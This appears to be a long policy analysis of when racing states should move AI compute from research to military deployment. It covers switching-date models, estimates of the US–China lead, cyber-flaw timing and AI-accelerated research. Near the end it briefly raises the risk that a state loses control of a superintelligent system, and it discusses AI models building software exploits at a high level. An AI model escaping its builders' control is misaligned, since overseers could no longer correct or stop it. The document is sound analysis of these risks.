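When h is close to zero, this is 1/g, as before. With g = 1 and h = 0.5, it lengthens from 12 months to about 17. If the window closes in 18 months, the state should now switch after a little over one month instead of six, because war could break out during research, before the system is deployed. When h is equal to or greater than g, the state should deploy at once, however far off the closing date is, because research improves the system no faster than the risk of war reduces the chance of having it ready in time.

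The risk of war has to be high to make much difference. With g = 1 and h = 0.1, roughly a one-in-ten chance of war within a year, the deployment phase is 12.6 months instead of 12. With g = 4, even h = 0.5 lengthens it only from 3 months to 3.2. For g = 1, the state should abandon research altogether only when the chance of war within the year reaches 63 per cent. An official who wants to stop research therefore needs to believe that war soon is much more than a possibility, at least if the technology is improving quickly.

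The same formula applies if the system is useful only until war begins, for example because the rival would then disconnect the networks the agencies were reading. But the model treats the risk of war, h, as fixed, whereas a real deployment may change it. Van Evera notes that Russia mobilised in 1914 partly because its leaders knew Germany was tempted to attack before Russia completed its armament programme.

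### How much the assumptions matter

No government knows when its window will close, but that uncertainty is not in itself a reason to deploy now. Suppose the window is equally likely to close after six months or 30, so the average is still 18. The lag is three months and g = 1. If the state deploys at once, its benefit is 3 or 27, an average of 15. If it does research for 15 months first, it gets nothing when the window closes early but about 42 when it closes late, an average of 21. Uncertainty favours research on average here because waiting gains so much if the window is long. A cautious government might still prefer to be sure of at least 3.

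Governments can also be prone to seeing windows that do not exist. In the late 1970s, many Americans believed that growing Soviet missile forces were opening a window of vulnerability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* noted that Henry Kissinger foresaw five to seven dangerous years, but that nobody could cite a Soviet authority for the idea. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and the window never existed. The same paper attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the sense of vulnerability that Soviet deployments created. Van Evera thinks this is the usual pattern, with windows "far more common in the minds of leaders than in reality".

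The harm from such a mistake depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a government believes its window will close in six months, but it will stay open for 18. With g = 1 and a three-month lag, it deploys at once and gets 15 instead of 15.4. With g = 4 and a one-month lag, it switches after two months and gets 29 instead of the 319 it could have had by waiting until month 14. The opposite mistake can be just as bad. If a government with slow progress and a three-month lag expects 18 months but has only six, it will switch in month 3, and its system will enter service on the day the window closes.

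The figure of 319 is doubtful because it comes from a system about 100 times as capable as today's, and few military tasks would yield 100 times the benefit. If benefits grow only with the square root of capability, the best deployment phase doubles, to 24 months when g = 1, and even the state with 18 months should deploy at once. Summarising intelligence reports is probably a task of this kind, because a much better model would save an analyst only a little more time. Other tasks have a threshold. A model that can almost break into a well-defended network is useless for that purpose, so an agency should wait for one that can and then use it immediately. A government could therefore be right to deploy a model for paperwork now while delaying its hacking campaign until the successor is ready.

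A lead must also pass a threshold to open a window of opportunity. Van Evera gives the example of a state that goes from half its rival's strength to twice its strength. If attackers need three-to-one superiority to win, neither side can conquer the other before or after the shift. Similarly, an AI model that finds twice as many flaws as the rival's may give no usable advantage if the rival can repair them all in time. The mathematical model also keeps T fixed, although research may lengthen the lead and so postpone the closing date.

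All-or-nothing allocation looks like the least realistic assumption. Sullivan writes that wealthy states pay for development and deployment in parallel, and cites the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Those contracts are better evidence that the Pentagon was hedging between suppliers. Splitting the chips between research and deployment still doesn't help if benefits are proportional to the number of chips in use. In the 18-month case, putting a tenth of the chips on deployment from the first day adds 0.3 to the benefit, because the early system works from month 3 until the better one replaces it in month 6. But it also slows research, which reduces the benefit by nearly 0.4.

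Diminishing returns reverse this result. An agency gives its first chips the most valuable work, so a tenth of the chips usually yields more than a tenth of the benefit. If the benefit grows with the square root of the number of chips, a tenth of them yields about 32 per cent of the full benefit. The early system then adds 0.95, and the total rises from 15.4 to 16. In such cases, the agency does best to deploy a little immediately and keep most of its compute in research until later.

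Returns can also diminish over time, which has the opposite effect on the main switch. Agencies search the most important networks first, so the tenth month of a campaign probably yields less than the first. If the total benefit grows with the square root of the time in use, the best deployment phase falls from 12 months to six when g = 1. The state with 18 months should then do research for nine months instead of three. The state with six months should still deploy at once, because the three-month lag leaves it only three months of use.

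The military's current uses of language models seem to need so few chips that a government can deploy now with very little delay to the successor. The switching date matters mainly for uses that could use a large share of the chips, such as searching all of a rival's software for flaws.

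## How long do leads in AI last, and how fast can armed forces use them?

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models three to eight months behind America's, depending on what researchers tested and when. Hackers and intelligence analysts can start using a new model within that time, but an army that has to rebuild its weapons and training around AI needs longer. The lead may still have some value to such an army.

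### Estimates of the lead

American and Chinese companies keep some models private, so outsiders compare the ones they can access. The best American models are mostly *closed*, meaning that customers can use them but the developer controls the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these *open-weight* models. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model is therefore a rough proxy for the American lead over China.

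*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with a general index of AI ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so the figure depends on the date of measurement.

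The lead looks longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

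The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held, with Kimi K3.1 Pro performing comparably to an Anthropic model from June.

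American officials tend to put the US lead over China in AI at six months. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, gave that figure in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He said the American advantage "nets out to probably" about that much, which sounds like a judgement. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, measures the gap, and in April it found China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months for the same model.

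The choice of test explains much of this spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to problems they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate for work that nobody has published as a test, including most military work.

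A model can also be close behind overall but far behind in one field. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's measure. But Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent on a set of hacking tests where the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model beat leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed two of them at turning flaws into working attacks. A developer that cares about one military use can evidently catch up faster there than elsewhere.

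The estimates show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, while AISI saw the gap in hacking shrink. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the lead may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. All these estimates measure how long rivals took to match models from the spring or summer, but a government needs to know how long they will take to match the one it has just obtained.

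### How leads disappear

Leads are short mainly because the ideas behind new models spread quickly. Kyle Dotterrer, an army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Physicists have understood fission for most of a century, yet only nine states have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can block its sale. AI developers publish their methods in detail, and the chips they need are commercial goods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, by combining techniques from Western research despite a severe shortage of chips. Other Chinese companies built on R1 within months.

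Published or stolen weights spread a capability faster still, since the recipient doesn't have to train anything. A model is a set of files, and a spy who copied them would end the lead in that model the same day. Dotterrer reports that within weeks of the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, programmers outside Meta had produced new variants, including compressed ones and ones that could handle images.

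A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. Stanford researchers did this in 2023, using answers from an OpenAI model to teach a small LLaMA model to follow instructions. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the cost at $600, compared with $82,000 to train the original LLaMA model. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because the $600 was spent on top of the $82,000. Still, Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed.

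Distillation requires access to the strong model's answers, so a government can slow it by keeping the model off the market. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons inside AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive military use before a breakthrough model goes on sale. The resulting delay would probably be shorter than it seems. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concedes that similarly capable models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind on Epoch AI's index, at 160 against 165.

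The American advantage in chips is less likely to vanish within months. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it, and with fewer chips it could run fewer copies at once. This hardly matters for summarising intelligence reports, which needs few chips, but it would matter when searching millions of programs for flaws. The side with seven times the chips could search seven times as much code with the same model.

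### Why a better score may not help in a war

AISI's hardest tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. These networks have no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model would have to expect both in a Chinese military network, so one that gets six steps further than its rival on the range could be caught at the same early step in a real attack.

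The price of an attempt may also matter more than a lead of a few months. AISI spent about $85 on a long run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that the same run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra attempts help if each has a small chance of success, but not if the cheaper model can never get past a certain step.

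Published comparisons of American and Chinese models do not show what each side's forces actually have. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, says that China also runs models it does not release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. American agencies had trouble running the newest models on their classified networks, so some analysts who were supposed to benefit from the lead were working with older ones.

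### Advantages that are lost through use

A capability can also expire because its owner uses it. An agency that breaks into a network through an unknown flaw risks showing the defender where the flaw is. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), built a small model of this problem. They give a cyber weapon two properties:

- *Stealth*, S, is the probability that the weapon will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now.
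- *Persistence*, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if its owner does not use it.

The stakes, meaning what the owner can gain by using the weapon, vary from one period to the next. Let V be the expected value of still having a working weapon next period. Using it now gains today's stakes plus S × V. Waiting gains P × V. Leaving aside the discount that Axelrod and Iliev apply to later gains, the owner should therefore use the weapon when today's stakes exceed

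(P − S) × V.

High persistence raises this threshold because the weapon will probably still work if its owner waits, while high stealth lowers it because the weapon can probably be used again. Axelrod and Iliev thought that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, fitted the model. Its makers could expect poor persistence and fairly good stealth, and the stakes were high, so they had strong reason to use it promptly.

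Suppose that breaking into a network is worth 1 in an ordinary month and 10 in a crisis, and that one month in ten brings a crisis. The table uses these invented numbers to compare using a flaw in the network every month with saving it for crises.

| Persistence (per month) | Stealth (per month) | Value if used every month | Value if saved for crises | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 10.5 | Save it |
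| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | Use it now |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Save it, narrowly |

In the first case, an unused flaw lasts 20 months on average, long enough for a crisis to be likely. In the second, it lasts two and a half months, so the agency would usually lose it before it mattered. With stealth at 0.5, the two policies are equally good when persistence is about 0.76, an average life of about four months. In the third case, defenders get much better at noticing intruders, and each use is so likely to expose the flaw that waiting becomes worthwhile again.

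AI that finds software flaws probably makes an attacker's advantage shorter-lived, since defenders can use it too. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it gained access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. An intelligence service with a stock of secret Firefox flaws must have expected to lose some of them that month, although outsiders can't know how many. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says browser makers used to settle for making attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford to use one up, but Mozilla now thinks defenders can win "decisively".

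Each fix can also help attackers. GLM-5.3 built $1,000 attacks from Firefox fixes before users had received the fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, even after the researchers had spent around $100,000. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

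Flaws of this kind have very low persistence, lasting only days, because Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. An agency couldn't save one for a crisis, but it could keep a model ready to build a new attack from each week's fixes. That ability may last as long as the agency's model stays ahead of the defenders' repairs. Using up one flaw matters less if the model can find another, so V in the formula falls and the agency should strike at lower stakes. The supply is still limited, since the recent Firefox attacks also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed in October after the researchers reported it.

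States also have to decide how much to let a rival know. Brendan Green and Austin Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), study military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Revealing one in peacetime can deter an adversary or improve a bargaining position, but it also gives the adversary time to find a countermeasure. In their account, a state should hide a capability if the adversary could easily counter it and the state has nothing else that could do the same job. If either condition is missing, the state can more safely reveal it. Late in the Cold War, the United States showed the Soviet Union some of its skill at hunting missile submarines but hid Canopy Wing, a programme to disrupt Soviet military command.

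A government that finds a single software flaw has a clear reason to hide it, since a defender who learns of the flaw can repair it. The government can more safely reveal a model that finds flaws, because a rival who knows about the model still has to find and repair the flaws one by one. It could therefore advertise the model to deter its rival while keeping each flaw secret. The American government had little choice about revealing Mythos, because Anthropic had announced the model publicly in April.

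The agencies' goals of breaking into foreign networks and repairing their own also conflict when both countries run the same software. If the NSA reports a Windows flaw to Microsoft, the repair protects the Pentagon and, a few weeks later, any Chinese ministry that installs updates. If the NSA keeps the flaw for an attack, American computers stay exposed. Keeping the flaw becomes more dangerous as open-weight models improve, because more people could find it. A short lead therefore strengthens the case for repairing flaws or attacking quickly, rather than holding flaws in reserve.

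### How long armed forces take

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some armed forces adopt an invention long before others. According to his theory of adoption capacity, adopting an innovation takes money and organisational change. The technology costs less if civilians also buy it, and the change is easier for armed forces that experiment a lot, define their main task broadly and have not had decades to settle into their habits. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the American and Japanese navies were using them better by the Second World War. Horowitz later applied the theory to AI and expected commercially developed AI to spread fast and give the first user only a limited advantage.

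Armed forces can adopt office software quickly. The Pentagon integrated one new version of Gemini in four days, and a directive from January 2026 allows 30 days for new commercial models in general. People use the software on computers and networks they already have, for work they already do, and if it makes a mistake, a colleague may notice before anyone acts on it.

Weapons and field units need more than cloud access to AI models. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides only cloud access, so troops cannot build the models into sensors or weapons, or rely on them once an enemy has cut their communications. The Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works without a connection, but it was still at an early stage months later. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get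 stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use". They lack clean data or clear authority to act, or they don't fit systems designed decades earlier.

Training people also takes years, and armies may then waste the training. Dotterrer was in the first group of officers whom the US Army sent to study AI and then back to military units. The programme lasts four years, and its graduates miss the posts they need for promotion while they are away. They have fared worse than the Army as a whole, despite strong academic records. The Army created a separate career track for AI officers in December 2025, which might help, but it will take several more years to produce experienced ones.

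Like Scharre, The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months militarily meaningless because armed forces need years to absorb AI. This is persuasive for weapons, but it leaves out the rival's own delay. Subtracting the fielding lag from the lead gives the window of advantage only if the rival can use or counter the capability as soon as it has an equal model. If the rival also needs time to field its model, and has no other counter, the window is

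lead + rival's fielding lag − own fielding lag.

Suppose the United States leads by six months and both countries need five years to build a new model into their weapons. American forces then get the capability in five years, six months before Chinese forces. If China needs only four and a half years, both get it at the same time, and if China needs four, its forces get it six months before American forces. The lead in models helps, but a ten per cent difference in adoption time is enough to cancel it.

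Dotterrer believes that China has the advantage in speed because its institutions are designed to move civilian technology into military use with little friction. This argument relies on how the institutions are designed and doesn't include a measurement of how long technology takes to get from a Chinese laboratory to a Chinese military unit. Without that measurement, nobody can fill in the second term of the formula.

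The claim that adoption takes years is too broad to cover hacking and analysis. The people who do this work are already in their posts and already use software, so a better model changes their speed more than their organisation. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, and the NSA was testing the model against protected foreign networks by August, four months after the announcement. Neither case shows how long a military campaign would take to bring results, because Mozilla can change its own browser at any time and the NSA was running a test, not an operation. But both suggest lags of weeks or a few months, which would fit within a six-month lead and possibly a three-month one.

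Defence takes longer than finding flaws, because a repair protects users only once they install it. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Many serious flaws became public in October 2026, which people soon called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency security teams were overstretched. Installing repairs is harder for armed forces than for browser makers, since armed forces may have to test a repair on every type of ship or aircraft that uses the software and wait for each vehicle to return to base. A government could therefore find most of the flaws in its own software during the lead and still have many of them unrepaired when the lead ends.

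Much of the long lag comes from preparation that armed forces need to do only once. A headquarters that has cleared its data, trained its staff and settled who may act on a model's advice can replace the model with a newer one in days. Deploying a mediocre model may therefore be worthwhile even during a lead too short to exploit, because the preparation will still be in place for the next lead.

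## Why might a racing state keep its computing power in research?

Preparing armed forces for AI takes few chips away from research, so the argument against early deployment applies mainly to uses that need many chips, such as a large search for software flaws. In the switching-date model, progress at g = 4 makes AI 55 times as capable in a year, so a month of searching with today's system would be worth about 13 hours of searching with next year's. Early use looks even worse if AI also speeds up AI research. A state that takes chips out of research then loses some progress this month, and its researchers have a worse model to work with next month than they otherwise would.

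### Does AI already speed up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records and internal messages, had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to them, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the grades. Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people.

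One obvious weakness is that Claude was grading Claude. The figure also measures who did the work, not how much faster the work went. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

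METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the speed of AI development at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

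A one-time improvement in training could also explain the doubling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index of AI ability began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement in training a year later, in which case the doubling gives no reason to expect another.

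The second body of evidence is OpenAI's pretraining losses. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, and METR then analysed 13 of them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity, a standard form of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

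This is a striking change, but the loss curve does not show what caused it. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce a steep fall without any help from AI. Kaplan (2026) also explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two such indices show no break in 2026 like the one in the loss data. As a hypothesis to explain this gap, METR suggests that models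 may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Neither Anthropic's 26 per cent nor OpenAI's loss curve measures military power. OpenAI's curve shows losses on its own code, and much of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers. Hacking is fairly similar to those tasks, because an attack on a network either works or fails, so progress on them may carry over to it. There is much less reason to expect the same speed-up in advising a commander or recognising a camouflaged vehicle.

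Making researchers faster also does not speed up progress by the same amount, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If the observed gain was fourfold, as the title supposes, Anthropic's estimate implies a gain of about 40 times, which is eight times Redwood's figure. A government deciding whether to wait for AI-driven research could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

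The largest disagreement is over whether the speed-up compounds, with each faster round of research speeding up the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. If research speed doubles only once, progress is faster from now on but does not keep accelerating.

### Adding feedback to the switching model

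In the earlier model, with a window closing in 18 months, a three-month fielding lag and g = 1, the best plan was three months of research followed by 12 months of use. Doubling g to 2 cuts the best period of use to six months, so the state should spend nine months on research.

That holds only if the rival's pace of progress stays the same. If the rival also speeds up and needs nine months to close the gap instead of 18, the best switching date is 9 − 3 − 6 = 0, so the state should deploy at once. Faster AI research does not make soldiers or procurement offices work faster, so the fielding lag takes up more of the shorter window. A shared speed-up can therefore favour early deployment.

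Research may also keep the window open for longer, which the earlier model ignored. Suppose each month of research moves the closing date back by b months. A state that does research for a time t then gets

e^(gt) × (T − F − (1 − b)t),

and for b below 1 the best switching date becomes

(T − F)/(1 − b) − 1/g,

or today if that is negative. The table uses a window that would close in six months without further research (T = 6) and a fielding lag of one month (F = 1).

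| Months added to the window by each month of research (b) | Best switching date if g = 1 | Best switching date if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At once | Month 2 |
| 0.5 | At once | Month 7 |
| 0.75 | Month 8 | Month 17 |
| 1 | Never | Never |

When b = 0.5, the state still has no reason to wait if progress is slow. If progress is fast, it should wait seven months, longer than the original window, for a benefit of 15.5 instead of 5.

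The value of b depends on what closes the window. If a rival ministry will replace its software in six months, American research won't change the date, so b is zero. If the window closes because the rival builds an equally good model, b measures how well research preserves the lead. At b = 1, a six-month lead stays at six months for as long as the leader keeps up its research, and at b = 0.5 it shrinks by half a month every month. Published estimates of the American lead show no clear trend, which suggests a value near 1 for models in general.

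At b = 1, the state's best choice in the model is never to deploy. Every month it has a better system and the same lead, so it postpones again. This is the logic of a pure development race, but it is absurd as a complete policy because the state never uses the AI it builds. A high enough risk of war would end the postponement, as in the earlier model. The state should also deploy its AI for any task the AI already does well enough.

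A state that misjudges b can lose much of what it could have gained. Suppose a state with g = 4 assumes b = 0.5 and waits until month 7 to switch, but the window closes in month 6 regardless of what it does. The state gets nothing, although switching in month 2 would have given it 5.8. If research does extend the window but the state ignores this and switches in month 2, it gets 7.8 instead of 15.5. This loss is larger, but the state still gets about half of what was possible rather than nothing.

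Compounding makes the case for waiting stronger but harder to recognise. Suppose the window closes in 12 months regardless, and deployment has a one-month lag. Progress runs at g = 1 for six months, then becomes six times as fast because AI has taken over much of the research. The state's payoff is 11 if it deploys at once, 8.2 if it switches in month 6, and 14.8 if it waits until month 9. For the first six months, officials who wanted immediate deployment would seem to have been right. If the state can switch in month 6 when no acceleration comes, waiting gives a higher payoff on average as long as the chance of acceleration is above about 42 per cent. The present evidence does not justify much confidence that the chance is above or below that figure.

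### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some writers think the reward for waiting is far larger than any factor in these examples. They expect research to lead to *artificial superintelligence*, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also expect the first state to build one to gain a *decisive military advantage*, meaning that even a rival with nuclear weapons could not resist it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts "complete dominance" for those who have superintelligence. If that is correct, a state wastes any chip that could bring superintelligence sooner by using it for a present-day military task, unless the task protects the state's lead.

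The argument needs several premises:

1. AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes extremely fast.
2. A small lead therefore grows into an enormous gap in capability.
3. The leader turns that gap into usable military power before the rival closes it.
4. This power can overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent.
5. The leader keeps control of its own system.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, state two conditions that correspond to parts of this list. Superintelligence must bring a sudden leap in military capability, and it must undermine existing deterrents, particularly nuclear ones. They aim to show that anyone who accepts the case for racing must also accept that the race is very dangerous, and they do not argue that either condition will be met.

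Whether the leap is sudden matters because military advantage is relative. If superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. Katzke and Futerman compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when technologies spread through economies over time and the leading developer did not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme. China could also steal the model's weights well into the period of rapid progress, though it might still be unable to compete because it has fewer chips to run the model on.

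Rapid progress widens a capability gap without necessarily making it last longer. Suppose the leader starts progressing 25 times as fast and the rival does the same six months later. At its widest, the gap equals more than 12 years of progress at the old pace, but the rival still reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader has those six months to build something that wins, or to stop the rival from following.

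In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Six months is a short time to manufacture anything. A superintelligent system might quickly design a better missile interceptor, but a country would need thousands of them, plus launchers and trained crews. Hacking avoids most of this delay, so the premise that capability can be turned into power is most plausible for attacks on networks. Proponents can reply that superintelligence would also speed up factories, but it would have to do so within the same six months.

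The premise about nuclear weapons is probably the weakest. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and expects that an attempt to disable an arsenal would probably leave some warheads usable, potentially dozens. An attack that disabled 95 per cent of 600 warheads would leave 30, enough to destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to be confident of success without a realistic test.

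Advocates of racing can easily leave out the premise that a state could control the AI system it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that only extremely rapid scaling would produce a decisive advantage, and that such scaling also carries the highest theoretical risk of losing control. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that built it if that state lost control.

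The five premises are unlikely to all hold, but governments may act on the argument anyway. Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A rival that expects this has a reason to launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a state from becoming stronger later. The leading state may then have to use some of its chips to defend its data centres, whatever it thinks of deployment in general.

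### Research and use in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the best-known depiction of a race under these assumptions. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, withholds a new model from the public and uses it mainly for AI research. Little of the compute goes to military use, because the side with the best research is expected to win.

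AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In the scenario based on these figures, China starts concentrating its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10 per cent of the world total, into a single national project. The leading American project gets 15 to 20 per cent of the world total, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

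One scenario illustrates how a state with fewer chips can stay close in research by giving up more of their other uses. It assumes that China commits two-thirds of its chips to one project, which leaves a third for everything else, including its armed forces and the rest of its economy. The American leader needs only about a fifth to a quarter of its country's chips. Under these assumptions, deploying AI widely would set back Chinese research more than it would American research.

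The AI Futures Project modelled what happens when AI supplies the researchers. In its example, AI makes the pool of research talent 1,000 times as large, and every AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because these workers have to share the same chips for their experiments. If this modelled result is roughly right, automation makes chips more valuable to research, and a government that diverts them to military use gives up more progress than it would today.

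Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's doubling at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. That comparison covers the speed of research at one company and does not test the scenario's assumptions about how states would divide their chips. By the scenario's own account, China would be in a strong position if rapid self-improvement came only in the 2030s, when China may be making far more of its own chips.

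### Could military use slow the race?

Deployment and research compete for chips, so deployment can also slow research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes using it to slow the most dangerous kind of AI research. The AI workers who called for a slowdown in July 2026 had asked the government to prepare ways of "pacing" automated AI development, and IFP tried to turn that vague word into a policy.

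Under IFP's proposal, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and skilled people out of that research. Some would go to inference and new applications, so that more people benefit from existing AI, and others to making AI safer or helping society withstand its misuse. The proposal would not affect research below the thresholds, and IFP accepts that even "paced" research might advance much faster than research does today.

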